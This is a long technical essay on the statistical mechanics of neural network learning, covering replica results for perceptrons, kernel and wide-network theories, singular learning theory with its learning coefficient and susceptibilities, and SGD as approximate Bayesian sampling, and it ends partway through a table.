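For a teacher and student with ±1 weights, the replica method reduces the problem to two equations:

r = ⟨tanh(√s z + s)⟩

s = α / (π√(1 − r²)) × ⟨1 / H(z√(r/(1 + r)))⟩

Here z is a bell-curve variable with variance 1, ⟨ ⟩ is now the average over z, and H(x) is the probability that such a variable exceeds x. The quantity s measures how strongly the data push each weight towards the teacher's value. Solving the equations gives the third column of the table. The last column is the error, here arccos(√r)/π, when all the students that fit the data vote on each new input.

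| Examples per weight | Overlap r | Error of one student | Error of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 41% | 32% |
| 1.0 | 0.56 | 31% | 23% |
| just below 1.245 | 0.70 | 26% | 19% |
| above 1.245 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The error of a single student jumps from 26% to zero at 1.245 examples per weight. This comes from a simpler form of the competition between energy and entropy, because every candidate has zero energy and only the number of candidates matters. The teacher itself (r = 1) always fits the data and has zero entropy. Below 1.245, exponentially many wrong students also fit the data, so a random draw almost never picks the teacher. Each example removes some of the wrong students, and at 1.245 their entropy reaches zero and only the teacher is left. With continuous weights, there are always other settings arbitrarily close to the teacher's, so the error falls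 gradually instead of jumping, roughly as 0.625/α when α is large.

Averaging Z instead of log Z would put the drop in the wrong place. With 1,000 weights, about 10^182 students differ from the teacher in exactly 150 weights. Each of them mislabels about 25% of inputs, so it fits a data set of 1,300 examples with probability about 10^−165. On average, about 10^17 of these students fit the data, but for a typical data set none do. Lyuu and Rivin proved in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* that the average number of students that fit the data but differ from the teacher grows exponentially with N up to 1.448 examples per weight and vanishes above that.

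A learner may fail to find the teacher even when it has enough data to identify it. Between 1.245 and 1.492 examples per weight, the poor solution with r below 1 remains a local maximum of the entropy. A learner that changes its weights step by step can stay near that solution, as water can stay liquid below its freezing point. Physicists call this range the hard phase.

*On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) examines the same model with learners other than a single randomly drawn student. The vote of all students has a smaller error than one student at every temperature and every number of examples. Three copies of a student, kept a suitable distance apart, can also generalise better. The error therefore depends on both the data and how the learner chooses among the solutions.

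### From replica formulas to proofs

Mathematicians confirmed that the drop exists before they could confirm where it occurs. In *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (1991), Eric Baum and Yuh-Dauh Lyuu proved that with 2.0821 examples per weight, the teacher is almost certainly the only perceptron that fits the examples.

Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved the replica formula in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*. Their theorem covers models, including the perceptron, that apply almost any function, with or without noise, to a weighted sum of the inputs. It replaces an integral over N weights with an optimisation over two numbers, and it gives the limits of log Z, of the overlap with the teacher and of the lowest achievable error. The proof gradually changes the original problem into a collection of one-weight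 problems that can be solved exactly, and tracks how log Z changes. They quote 1.249 for the binary perceptron's threshold, whereas the equations give 1.245.

The theorem requires independent random inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, up to technical conditions. It also requires a student that knows the form of the teacher and the distribution of the teacher's weights. It does not cover random labels, because they have no teacher. According to Lucibello and Malatesta, the capacity of 0.833 was not proved until 2024, 35 years after it was calculated. *A note on the capacity of the Binary perceptron* (2024) fully proves a simpler result, that the capacity is below 0.847.

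Unlike these results, the older theory of learning founded by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis limits the error in the worst case over all possible data distributions. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, uses ideas from physics to derive bounds that can be considerably tighter. These bounds also reproduce the shape of learning curves (graphs of error against the number of examples), including sudden drops. A worst-case bound cannot show such drops because it must also hold for data on which none occur.

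### Wide networks and their kernels

A perceptron has no hidden layers. Extending the calculation to deeper networks is hard because a weight's effect depends on the weights in other layers. Theorists have avoided this problem by studying networks with extremely wide hidden layers. Huang and Deng explain that the features these layers compute barely change during training. The network then behaves like kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new input from the labels of similar training inputs, using a fixed function called the kernel to measure similarity. In *Thinking of Neural Networks Like a Physicist* (2026), Sandbrink, Sarao Mannelli and Krzakala contrast this "lazy" regime with feature learning, in which all the weights adapt to the task.

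Abdulkadir Canatar, Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan applied the replica method to kernel regression in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020). They split the function to be learned into components, one for each of the kernel's natural patterns. Each pattern has an eigenvalue η, which says how strongly the kernel favours it. After P examples without label noise, the share of a component that remains unlearned is proportional to

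1 / (1 + Pη/κ)²

where κ depends on P and on all the eigenvalues together, but is the same for every component. When Pη is nine times κ the fraction is 1%, and when Pη is a ninth of κ it is 81%. Kernel regression therefore learns the patterns with large eigenvalues first. A task is easy when most of it lies in those patterns.

The formula works for any kernel and any distribution of inputs, and it predicts that extra data can temporarily raise the error if the labels are noisy. Its learning curves matched experiments on real images and synthetic data, which is strong evidence because the theory has no constants to fit. However, each prediction requires the kernel's eigenvalues and the makeup of the target function. For real images, these have to be estimated from a large labelled data set, so the theory is better at explaining a learning curve than at forecasting one for a new task. The theory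 also leaves out feature learning because it keeps the kernel fixed.

Qianyi Li and Haim Sompolinsky (2021), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, allowed the hidden weights to learn but removed the non-linear functions between layers. Such a network can only compute a linear function, but training it is not a linear problem because the loss depends on products of weights. They integrated over the weights one layer at a time, from the output backwards. Each integration changes the kernel's scale but not its shape. The result is exact when the width and the number of examples grow in a fixed ratio, and it makes no assumption about the inputs or labels. They also proposed an approximate version for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Its predictions largely matched simulations of ReLU networks over a wide range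 of settings.

Rosalba Pacelli and colleagues (2023), in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks beyond the infinite-width limit*, derived an approximate partition function for non-linear networks in the same limit. For one hidden layer, it gives an explicit formula for the error, which agreed well with simulations on image data. The limit still restricts what the network can learn, because a network with N inputs and about N units per layer has about N² weights but only about N examples. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, point out that in this regime a fully connected network is equivalent to a kernel with optimally chosen regularisation and learns features only weakly.

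### Networks with as many examples as weights

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues studied the harder case in which the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights. Their networks have d inputs and hidden layers whose width is a fixed multiple of d, and they learn from αd² examples. A typical test used d = 200 and a single hidden layer of 100 units, giving 20,000 hidden weights. At α = 3 there were 120,000 examples, or six per weight. A random teacher network of the same design generates the labels, with noise added.

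The replica calculation now also requires random matrix theory, because the order parameters include overlaps between whole matrices. The calculation predicts two phases for a network with one hidden layer. With little data, the student learns the best quadratic approximation to the teacher, and none of its hidden units resembles any individual unit of the teacher. Above a critical α, hidden units begin to align with particular units of the teacher, which the paper calls specialisation. Units with the largest output weights align first. In networks with two hidden layers, the first layer specialises before the second, and deeper teachers require more data per layer.

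To test the formulas, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues drew weights from the posterior by Monte Carlo sampling. The measured errors and overlaps closely followed the predicted curves, but the samplers started from the teacher's own weights. This is a fair way to check an equilibrium formula because it avoids waiting for the system to reach equilibrium, though it doesn't test whether a learner starting from random weights would reach it.

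Other experiments started from random weights. The sampler quickly reached the error of the quadratic approximation and then stalled. When the teacher's output weights took only a few distinct values, the time to escape this plateau grew exponentially with d. When the output weights were drawn from a bell curve, the tests were inconclusive. Adam, a widely used variant of SGD, also stalled. With ReLU units, its error settled at twice that of the quadratic solution, the error predicted for a single posterior sample. Averaging many samples halves this error. When the student had 500 hidden units and the teacher 100, Adam did about as well as an average of five samples, for which the theory gives 1.2 times the quadratic solution's error. So the theory predicted the error at which a practical algorithm stalled, even though the algorithm never reached equilibrium. Direct experiments are needed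 to determine whether ordinary training resembles posterior sampling in realistic networks.

Most of these formulas are unproved and assume that the outputs of different posterior samples on the same new input are jointly Gaussian. In one check, the measured distribution differed from the predicted one by 1.5% on average. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues conjecture that the theory is exact for some classes of non-linear function, but they are less sure when the calculation requires the matrix integrals. For hidden units that square their input, comparison with an independent rigorous result shows that their equations select the wrong phase in some narrower networks. The error in log Z is at most about 1%, and they suspect numerical inaccuracy but cannot rule out a flaw in the theory.

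### Which assumptions survive contact with real data

The assumption of random inputs is the easiest to relax. A weighted sum of many inputs nearly follows a bell curve whatever the inputs are, so often only their variances and correlations affect the result. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with each image shrunk to 12 by 12 pixels. Their theory matched the measured error well except when there were few examples. They attribute the mismatch to a few very strong correlations between pixels, which the theory leaves out.

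The labels in that experiment still came from a random network, not from the digits' identities. The kernel theories handle real labels, but only when the features are fixed or change weakly. None of the theories above combines strong feature learning with a real task. This gap matters for large language models. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues place these models in a similar regime to their own networks, because computation is used most efficiently when weights and training tokens increase in equal proportion. But text has structure that a random teacher does not provide.

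Assuming a matched student is also artificial, because nobody knows the design of the process that labels real images. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) relaxes this assumption for restricted Boltzmann machines and for Hopfield networks with higher-order energies by giving the student limited knowledge of the teacher's architecture. The matched case is then one line in a larger diagram of possible behaviours. Away from that line, the teacher is no longer guaranteed to look like another sample from the posterior, a property that simplified the replica calculation.

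Statistical mechanics predicts whole learning curves for the idealised learners, sometimes to within a few per cent and sometimes with proof, whereas a worst-case bound gives only an upper limit on the error. The perceptron also shows the limits of the explanation. Given 0.5 random labels per weight, a perceptron with ±1 weights still has exponentially many settings that fit every example, and each is right only half the time on new inputs. Given the same number of labels from a teacher, a randomly chosen setting that fits them is right 59% of the time. The energy function, temperature and method of calculation are the same in both cases. The perceptron generalises in the second case because the labels follow a rule that its weights can express.

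## Singular learning theory and the volume of good solutions

The perceptron calculations rely on random inputs and on the symmetries of one simple network. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, needs neither. It keeps the network fixed while the number of examples n grows without limit. It covers almost any model whose loss is an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes the loss near every point, but it gives only the leading terms of the free energy.

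The theory starts from the partition function over the weights,

Z = ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw

where L(w) is the log-loss averaged over the n training examples and φ is the prior. The factor exp(−nL(w)) is the probability that the weights w assign to the whole training set, so Z is that probability averaged over the prior. Statisticians call Z the evidence and use it to compare models. The same integral over one region of weight space, divided by Z, is the region's posterior probability. A region with a low free energy, F = −log Z, is therefore a probable one.

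In a classical statistical model, such as a straight line fitted to points, each parameter setting gives different predictions, and the loss rises quadratically in every direction from its minimum. Watanabe calls such models regular and all others singular. Neural networks are singular. For example, if the outgoing weights of a hidden unit are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. The best settings then form curves and surfaces, which may cross each other, and the usual quadratic approximation to the loss is no longer accurate.

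### The learning coefficient

Let V(ε) be the volume of weight space in which the loss, averaged over all possible data, is within ε of its minimum. Watanabe proved that as ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The whole number m, the multiplicity, adds a slowly varying factor and is often 1.

For a single weight with loss w², the region with loss below ε runs from −√ε to √ε, so its length shrinks as the square root of ε and λ is 1/2. For the loss w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. Cutting the allowed loss by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the first region a hundredfold and the second only tenfold. A low λ therefore means that a lot of volume remains at very low loss.

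If each weight contributes its own term to the loss, the coefficients add up. A model with d weights and a quadratic loss in each has λ = d/2, the value for every regular model, while a weight that has no effect contributes nothing. The loss w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has three weights but a coefficient of 1, the same as a regular model with two weights. If the loss is instead the product of the terms, λ is the smallest of their coefficients, so w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = 1/4.

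The coefficient is easily confused with the width of a valley. The region for 100w² is ten times narrower than the region for w², but it shrinks at the same rate, so both have λ = 1/2. For this reason Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, advise against thinking of the coefficient as the breadth of a basin. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, describe it in terms of information: λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the allowed loss halves. They also prove that λ stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse, although volume itself does not. (Replacing a weight by its cube is not such a change, because the cube root is not smooth at zero.)

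Exact values of the learning coefficient are hard to find because they require resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry. Mathematicians have found them for only a few kinds of network, including deep linear networks, which Miki Aoyagi solved. For three-layer networks with analytic activation functions, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives an upper bound. A singularity does not guarantee a low coefficient. In *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, Graziani (2026) studied networks with polynomial activations and found that the coefficient stays at d/2 at unusual singular points where one would expect it to drop. Here d is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the architecture's symmetries.

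### Free energy and the amount of data

The link from volume to free energy takes one step. With n examples, exp(−nL) is appreciable only where the loss exceeds its minimum L* by no more than about 1/n. That region has a volume of about n^(−λ), so Z is roughly exp(−nL*) n^(−λ), and

F ≈ nL* + λ log n

For the loss w², the integral is exactly √(π/n), and its negative logarithm is about ½ log n − 0.57. Watanabe's theorem generalizes this, adding a correction of −(m−1) log log n and a random term that stays bounded as n grows. Lau and colleagues apply the formula to the neighbourhood of a single minimum and call the exponent there the local learning coefficient.

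The two terms can favour different solutions. Suppose a network can solve a task in two ways, and the simpler solution has a coefficient lower by 10 but a loss higher by 0.01 per example. Its free energy minus that of the other solution is 0.01n − 10 log n. With 1,000 examples this is 10 − 69, or −59, so the simpler solution is more probable by a factor of e^59. With 20,000 examples it is 200 − 99, or +101, so the more accurate solution is more probable by a factor of e^101. The two are equally probable at about 9,100 examples, and 500 examples either side of that point the odds are already about 85 to 1. The bounded terms can move this point by roughly 110 examples for each unit by which they differ between the two solutions.

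This is the competition between the lone state and the group of 100, with the number of examples acting as inverse temperature. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives exact coefficients for a small network that compresses six features into two dimensions and reconstructs them. A solution that arranges five features as a pentagon has a coefficient of 7 and a loss of 0.06874. A hexagon of all six features has a coefficient of 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819. The hexagon constrains three more parameters, which adds 3/2 to its coefficient. If these losses are taken as the energy per example, the leading terms favour the pentagon below about 450 examples and the hexagon above. A modified pentagon has the same coefficient as the hexagon and a higher loss, so to this order it is never the best choice.

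The formula also predicts how well a network generalises. The ratio of Z for n + 1 examples to Z for n is the probability that the posterior, averaged over its weights, gives to the next example. The expected loss on that example is therefore the expected increase in F when it is added, or about L* + λ/n. If λ is 50, a Bayesian learner with 10,000 examples has a loss about 0.005 above the best achievable, whether the network has a hundred weights or a million. In classical statistics, this excess grows with the number of weights. So overparameterised models can generalise, at least if they learn by sampling the posterior and n is large enough for the formula to hold.

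### Estimating the coefficient in a real network

Lau and colleagues estimate λ by measuring how much the loss rises when noise jostles a trained network. If the energy nL is multiplied by an inverse temperature β, the partition function near a minimum w* is proportional to exp(−nβL(w*)) (nβ)^(−λ). Differentiating its logarithm with respect to β gives the average energy, as for any Boltzmann distribution, and the result is nL(w*) + λ/β. Rearranged, this is

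λ = nβ (⟨L⟩ − L(w*))

where ⟨L⟩ is the average loss of the jostled weights. For one weight with loss w², the jostled weight has a variance of 1/(2nβ), and the formula returns exactly 1/2. In physical terms λ is a heat capacity, the rate at which average energy rises with temperature.

The sampler is Welling and Teh's version of Langevin dynamics. It starts at the trained weights and takes noisy steps computed from random batches of data, with a spring-like penalty that pulls it back towards the starting point. The theoretically recommended value of β is 1/log n. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the penalty leaves the coefficient unchanged under suitable conditions.

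They tested the method on deep linear networks, whose true coefficients can be calculated from Aoyagi's formulas. The estimates were accurate in networks of up to 100 million parameters, including when SGD had to find the minimum first. They then trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries over part of the previous step) each gave a lower estimate and higher test accuracy, even though most runs reached a training loss of about zero. Nobody knows the true coefficient of such a network, so only comparisons between similar networks are meaningful.

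In this procedure, researchers add noise after training to impose a Boltzmann distribution, which they use to measure the loss landscape around the trained weights. A successful measurement is not evidence that training itself drew the weights from such a distribution.

### Stages of training

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a small language model with about 3 million parameters. They split the run at the points where the estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in the model's behaviour.

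| Training steps | Main change in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | Uses position and learns common short phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | First-layer attention heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Second-layer induction heads form |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

An attention head selects which earlier tokens to use. Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated text. For example, after "Prior Art" has appeared once, they help predict "Art" the next time "Prior" appears. Induction heads and the heads that attend to the previous token make up the induction circuit.

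A second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. It ignored the examples for the first 1,000 steps and had learned to use them by step 40,000. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its estimated learning coefficient fell substantially, and the model became worse on unusually large inputs. Over the same period, many weights in its normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, went to zero, so the loss depended on fewer parameters.

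Other random seeds gave similar stages, and in the regression model, measures based on the curvature of the loss did not show the boundaries clearly. The evidence is still correlational, as Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge. In singular learning theory's standard account, the posterior moves to solutions with lower loss and higher coefficients as data accumulate, as from the pentagon to the hexagon. But the coefficient also fell in the language model between steps 6,500 and 8,500. A solution with a lower coefficient at equal loss has lower free energy, but no theory yet explains when training should find one.

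### Memorising and generalising

Modular addition, or clock arithmetic, is a useful test because a network can either learn the rule or memorise the table. Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, trained networks of about 500 to 8,000 neurons to add two numbers modulo a prime p. For networks that generalised, the estimated learning coefficient grew in proportion to p, with a slope about double the theoretical minimum for a network with a single circuit for the task. Each of these networks had learned at least four such circuits. For the largest prime, the number ranged from four to seven, yet the estimates for those runs were within about 10% of each other.

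They also trained the same kind of network on tables filled in at random, which have no rule to find. The estimate then grew roughly as p². For tables up to 25 by 25, it differed from the number of memorised entries by an almost constant amount, but the fit was worse for larger tables. If memorising an addition table gives as high an estimate as memorising a random one, the rule has the lower free energy once p is large, and a Bayesian learner will favour it. However, the experiment did not compare the two solutions on the same data.

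During training, the estimate also followed the test loss, although it used only training data. A reader replied that the falling training loss could explain this just as well. The authors caution that estimates made before the network settles at a minimum depend heavily on the sampler's settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses the same idea to treat grokking, in which a network generalises long after fitting its training data, as a choice between regions of weight space with different coefficients.

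Much larger networks have no known rule or exact coefficient to check estimates against. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) used compression as an independent check on estimates for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They first proved that data can be transmitted by sending a model and then the data encoded with it, using a code whose excess length grows as λ log n. A network with a lower coefficient should therefore need less precision in its weights. In their experiments, models with higher estimates were harder to compress. For quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, the relation was linear over a large part of training. These results support the estimate as a measure of complexity at this scale, but they don't establish that its absolute value is correct.

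### Susceptibilities

The same local sampling can show which parts of a network respond to which data. In physics, a susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a weak external influence, such as the magnetisation that a small magnetic field produces. In *Structural Inference* (2025), Baker, Wang and colleagues replace the field with a slight change in the data, for instance a little more computer code in a language model's mixture of texts. The quantity that responds, φ, is the loss when only the weights of one attention head vary and the rest of the network stays frozen. If ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original mixture, the susceptibility is

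χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities fluctuate together. The formula follows from differentiating a Boltzmann average. It means that nobody has to retrain the network on altered data, because the fluctuations around the trained weights already contain the response.

The new data can be as small as a single token in a given context. A negative value then suggests that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value suggests that it works against the prediction. Baker and colleagues computed these values for the 16 heads of a 3-million-parameter language model and extracted the patterns that account for most of the variation. The strongest pattern accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly the same for all heads and tracked word boundaries. The next accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated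 the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven in all four models they trained from different seeds. Earlier studies had already identified the circuit, so the method recovered known structure without using that knowledge. Baker and colleagues say the main limitation is the quality of the sampling, because the effect of the sampler's settings on the results is poorly understood.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, extended the analysis to 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. Tokens with similar susceptibilities formed 510 interpretable clusters, such as words that begin sentences, the exponent 2 in formulas, and the opening brackets of multiple-choice answers. Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a larger Pythia model. Sparse autoencoders break a network's internal activity into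 many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The clusters remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) has since applied the method to networks that learn from physical data.

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) provides stronger evidence than a correlation because it intervenes on the training data. Wang and Murfet trained transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that two rules fitted perfectly. One rule checks that the brackets are properly nested. The other checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones, so it accepts the string ")(", which the first rule rejects. They used susceptibilities to calculate which training examples would raise the coefficient of one solution relative to the other, then reweighted those examples. Retraining on the reweighted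 data changed the proportion of networks that learned each rule. In a small language model, similar reweighting sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit.

The experiment tests a prediction about SGD that comes from a theory about the posterior. Wang and Murfet note that the correspondence between SGD and the posterior "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem", and present their results as further evidence for it.

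### Whether a low coefficient means a simple function

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. Networks can express many functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples, so an explanation has to show why training picks one that generalises. Singular learning theory shows that the posterior favours solutions with low learning coefficients, but explaining generalisation also requires assuming that these solutions correspond to simple functions, which the theorems do not establish. A Bayesian learner's preferences depend on its prior and on the map from parameters to functions, and Skalse objects that the theory abstracts from both.

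Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that produces polynomials of degree four:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

Many of these polynomials fit a single data point. Skalse argues that x⁴ has a lower learning coefficient than a simpler function because the parameters can move in more directions without changing it, so the model is biased towards the more complicated function.

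Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, replied that many parameter settings also produce the zero function, and that it was not obvious which of the two had the lower λ. A calculation supports his doubt. If the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients of the polynomial, each contributes 1/2 to λ, whether its correct value is zero or not, so every polynomial in the model has λ = 5/2. Only the multiplicity differs, at 11 for the constant function 1 and 7 for x⁴. The higher multiplicity gives the constant, which is the simpler function, a free energy lower by 4 log log n, or about 9 with 10,000 examples. If the only data point is the one that the polynomials have to fit, λ is 1/2 for all of them.

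Skalse's general point does not depend on this example, and Murfet accepted it. Lau, Murfet and their colleagues went on to construct a cleaner case, with a single weight w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

Suppose a model with one parameter w computes a random lookup table at w = 0 and a simple function, such as the identity, at w = 1. Near w = 0 the squared error grows as w¹⁶, so the learning coefficient is 1/16. Near w = 1 the error is quadratic and the coefficient is 1/2. The posterior therefore favours the table when both fit the data equally well.

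Murfet answers that the coefficient measures how much information it takes to refine an almost correct setting of the weights in a particular model. A different architecture can therefore give the same function a different coefficient. The coefficient was never meant to measure the complexity of the function itself, which mathematicians define as the length of the shortest program that computes it. Lau and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of complexity are correlated in real networks, because weights act more like a program's source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. The modular addition results are consistent with this for one task.

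Murfet and Skalse disagree less than they first appear to. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining how overparameterised models can generalise at all, but does not explain why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. It does reduce that second question to why networks have low coefficients on such data, which Murfet considers progress. Skalse thinks that low coefficients probably do go with simple functions in neural networks, but that assuming a bias towards simple functions makes the rest of the theory unnecessary. Skalse also objects to the limit of infinite data, where classical learning theory already guarantees good generalisation. A theorem about unlimited data does not explain why networks generalise from few examples relative to what they can express. Skalse does expect the theory to help explain sudden changes during training.

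### Whether real networks reach the asymptotic regime

Dmitry Vaintrob, who worked on the modular addition experiments, accepts both Bayesian learning as a model and Watanabe's theorem, but argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (2025) that real networks are nowhere near the limit the theorem describes. The theorem holds the number of weights fixed while the data grows, but real networks have a great many weights. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee the result is exponential in some power of the number of weights.

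The singularity also has to be exact. For the loss w⁴ + 0.0001w², the quadratic term dominates once the allowed loss is below about 10⁻⁸, so the true coefficient is 1/2. But any measurement with fewer than about 100 million effective examples will give something close to 1/4. The measured value is more informative here, but it describes the loss at a particular scale, and Watanabe's limit does not determine it. Almost any imperfection in a real network, such as limited numerical precision, can have the same effect as the small quadratic term.

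In this example a nearby singular model, w⁴, still predicts the measurement. Vaintrob argues that large networks often have no such model, and gives two cases. In one, networks learn modular addition under a squared loss, and experiments confirm the free energy predicted by a mean-field theory, which treats each neuron as a random draw from a common distribution. To leading order, each neuron adds a fixed amount to the free energy, calculated by integrating numerically over that distribution. Watanabe's coefficients must be rational numbers, but this amount is not rational, and no single singular point controls it.

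The second case is the approximation of a weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones, as in a popular method for adapting language models efficiently. Singular learning theory handles this exactly if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are zero and the rest are clearly larger. In trained networks, most of them instead fall off gradually, roughly as i^(−α) for the i-th value, with α between 0.3 and 0.5, so no gap separates the important directions from the negligible ones. At α = 0.5, 100 singular values exceed 0.1, 400 exceed 0.05 and 10,000 exceed 0.01. The effective number of parameters keeps rising as more data makes smaller singular values detectable, whereas the theory requires a constant λ. According to Vaintrob, the theory's prediction for the free energy is wrong here even in the power of n with which it grows.

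The published estimates are consistent with this criticism. The most precise confirmation, in deep linear networks, used data generated by a network of the same kind, so the singularities were exact by construction. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether one of the theory's main technical conditions holds for real data. For language models, Hoogland and colleagues sampled at a much higher temperature than the theory recommends because the recommended temperature made the sampler unstable or very slow. Their nβ was about 22, while the recommended β would give about 72,000 for a data set of a million examples.

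Vaintrob does not dismiss the measurements, but would describe them in the language of physics, as heat capacities and susceptibilities at a stated temperature. The modular addition estimates and Baker and colleagues' susceptibilities depend on standard relations between fluctuations and responses, which hold for any Boltzmann distribution, with or without singularities. On that reading, the estimates that Urdshals and colleagues found to track compressibility are evidence about how the loss behaves around trained weights at the scale of the sampling, and would remain so even if Watanabe's limit never applied to a language model.

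## Whether training by gradient descent reaches a Boltzmann distribution

Researchers who estimate a learning coefficient add noise to make the weights follow a Boltzmann distribution. The claim that SGD's batch noise also produces a Boltzmann distribution rests on a short derivation, and researchers have since tested most of the derivation's assumptions.

### From batch noise to a temperature

One step of SGD with learning rate η is new w = w − ηg, where g is the gradient averaged over a batch of B examples. Over all possible batches, the average of g is ∇L, the gradient of the training loss. Each step is therefore a downhill move plus a random error. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, make four assumptions about the error and the loss:

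1. The error follows a bell curve. This is plausible because g is an average of B separate terms, and the central limit theorem says that such averages approach a bell curve if the terms have finite variance. The covariance of the error, which records its variance in every direction and the correlations between directions, is C/B, where C describes the gradients of single examples.
2. C is the same everywhere that SGD goes.
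3. The steps are small enough for a continuous random process, described by a stochastic differential equation, to stand in for them.
4. The loss near the minimum is a quadratic bowl.

Under these assumptions the weights settle into a bell curve centred on the minimum. Its shape depends on C as well as on the loss, so it is not yet a Boltzmann distribution for the loss. That takes a further assumption, that the noise is isotropic: it has the same variance σ² in every direction and no correlations between directions. A step then becomes

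new w = w − η∇L(w) + (ησ/√B) ξ

which is a step of Langevin dynamics with the training loss as energy. Langevin kicks have variance 2ηT and these have variance η²σ²/B, so the two match if

T = ησ²/(2B)

With a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 100 and σ² = 1, the temperature is 0.0005. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves it unchanged.

If the noise is isotropic and constant, the argument no longer needs the quadratic bowl, and exp(−L/T) holds across the whole landscape. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, use this case to compare two minima, A and B. (The temperature formula they print has a different numerical factor, which does not follow from their own equation.) With the factor corrected, the ratio of probabilities at low temperature is

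p_A/p_B = √(det H_B / det H_A) × exp((L_B − L_A)/T)

Here H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its determinant is the product of the curvatures in all directions. Suppose A has a quarter of B's curvature in 100 directions and the same curvature elsewhere. The square root of det H_B / det H_A is then 2^100, about 10^30, so A is more probable than B unless its loss exceeds B's by more than 69T, which is 0.035 at a temperature of 0.0005.

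To test the role of η/B, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained an image classifier, VGG11, on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, and again with both five times larger. The learning curves were very similar. In four-layer networks trained on pictures of clothing, a higher ratio went with flatter minima and better accuracy on held-out images. The matching curves support the Gaussian and small-step assumptions, but they do not test the Boltzmann form, because the ratio would control the strength of the noise whatever its shape.

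The temperature also links SGD to Bayesian statistics. When the energy is the average loss, the posterior for N examples has temperature 1/N, so under isotropic noise SGD samples from it if the learning rate is η = 2B/(Nσ²). For 50,000 examples, batches of 100 and σ² = 1, this rate is 0.004. Mandt and colleagues prove that the same formula, with σ² averaged over directions, gives the closest match to the posterior when the noise is not isotropic. An exact match requires multiplying each step by the inverse of the noise covariance, which is impractical for a large network because that matrix has a row and a column for every weight. They tested the theory on small models, including a linear regression on wine-quality data, where the observed covariance of the weights closely matched the predicted one.

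### A bowl with two curvatures

An example with two weights shows how much the assumption of isotropic noise matters. Suppose the loss is ½x² + 5y², which has curvature 1 along x and 10 along y, and the learning rate η is 0.01. In a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηh, which reduces its variance by a fraction of about 2ηh. If the batch gradient has variance c in that direction, its noise adds η²c to the variance of the weight at each step. The two effects cancel when the variance of the weight is ηc/(2h). The average energy is half the curvature times this variance, or ηc/4, so it depends on the noise but not on the curvature.

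| | Along x (curvature 1) | Along y (curvature 10) |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal noise:** gradient variance | 1 | 1 |
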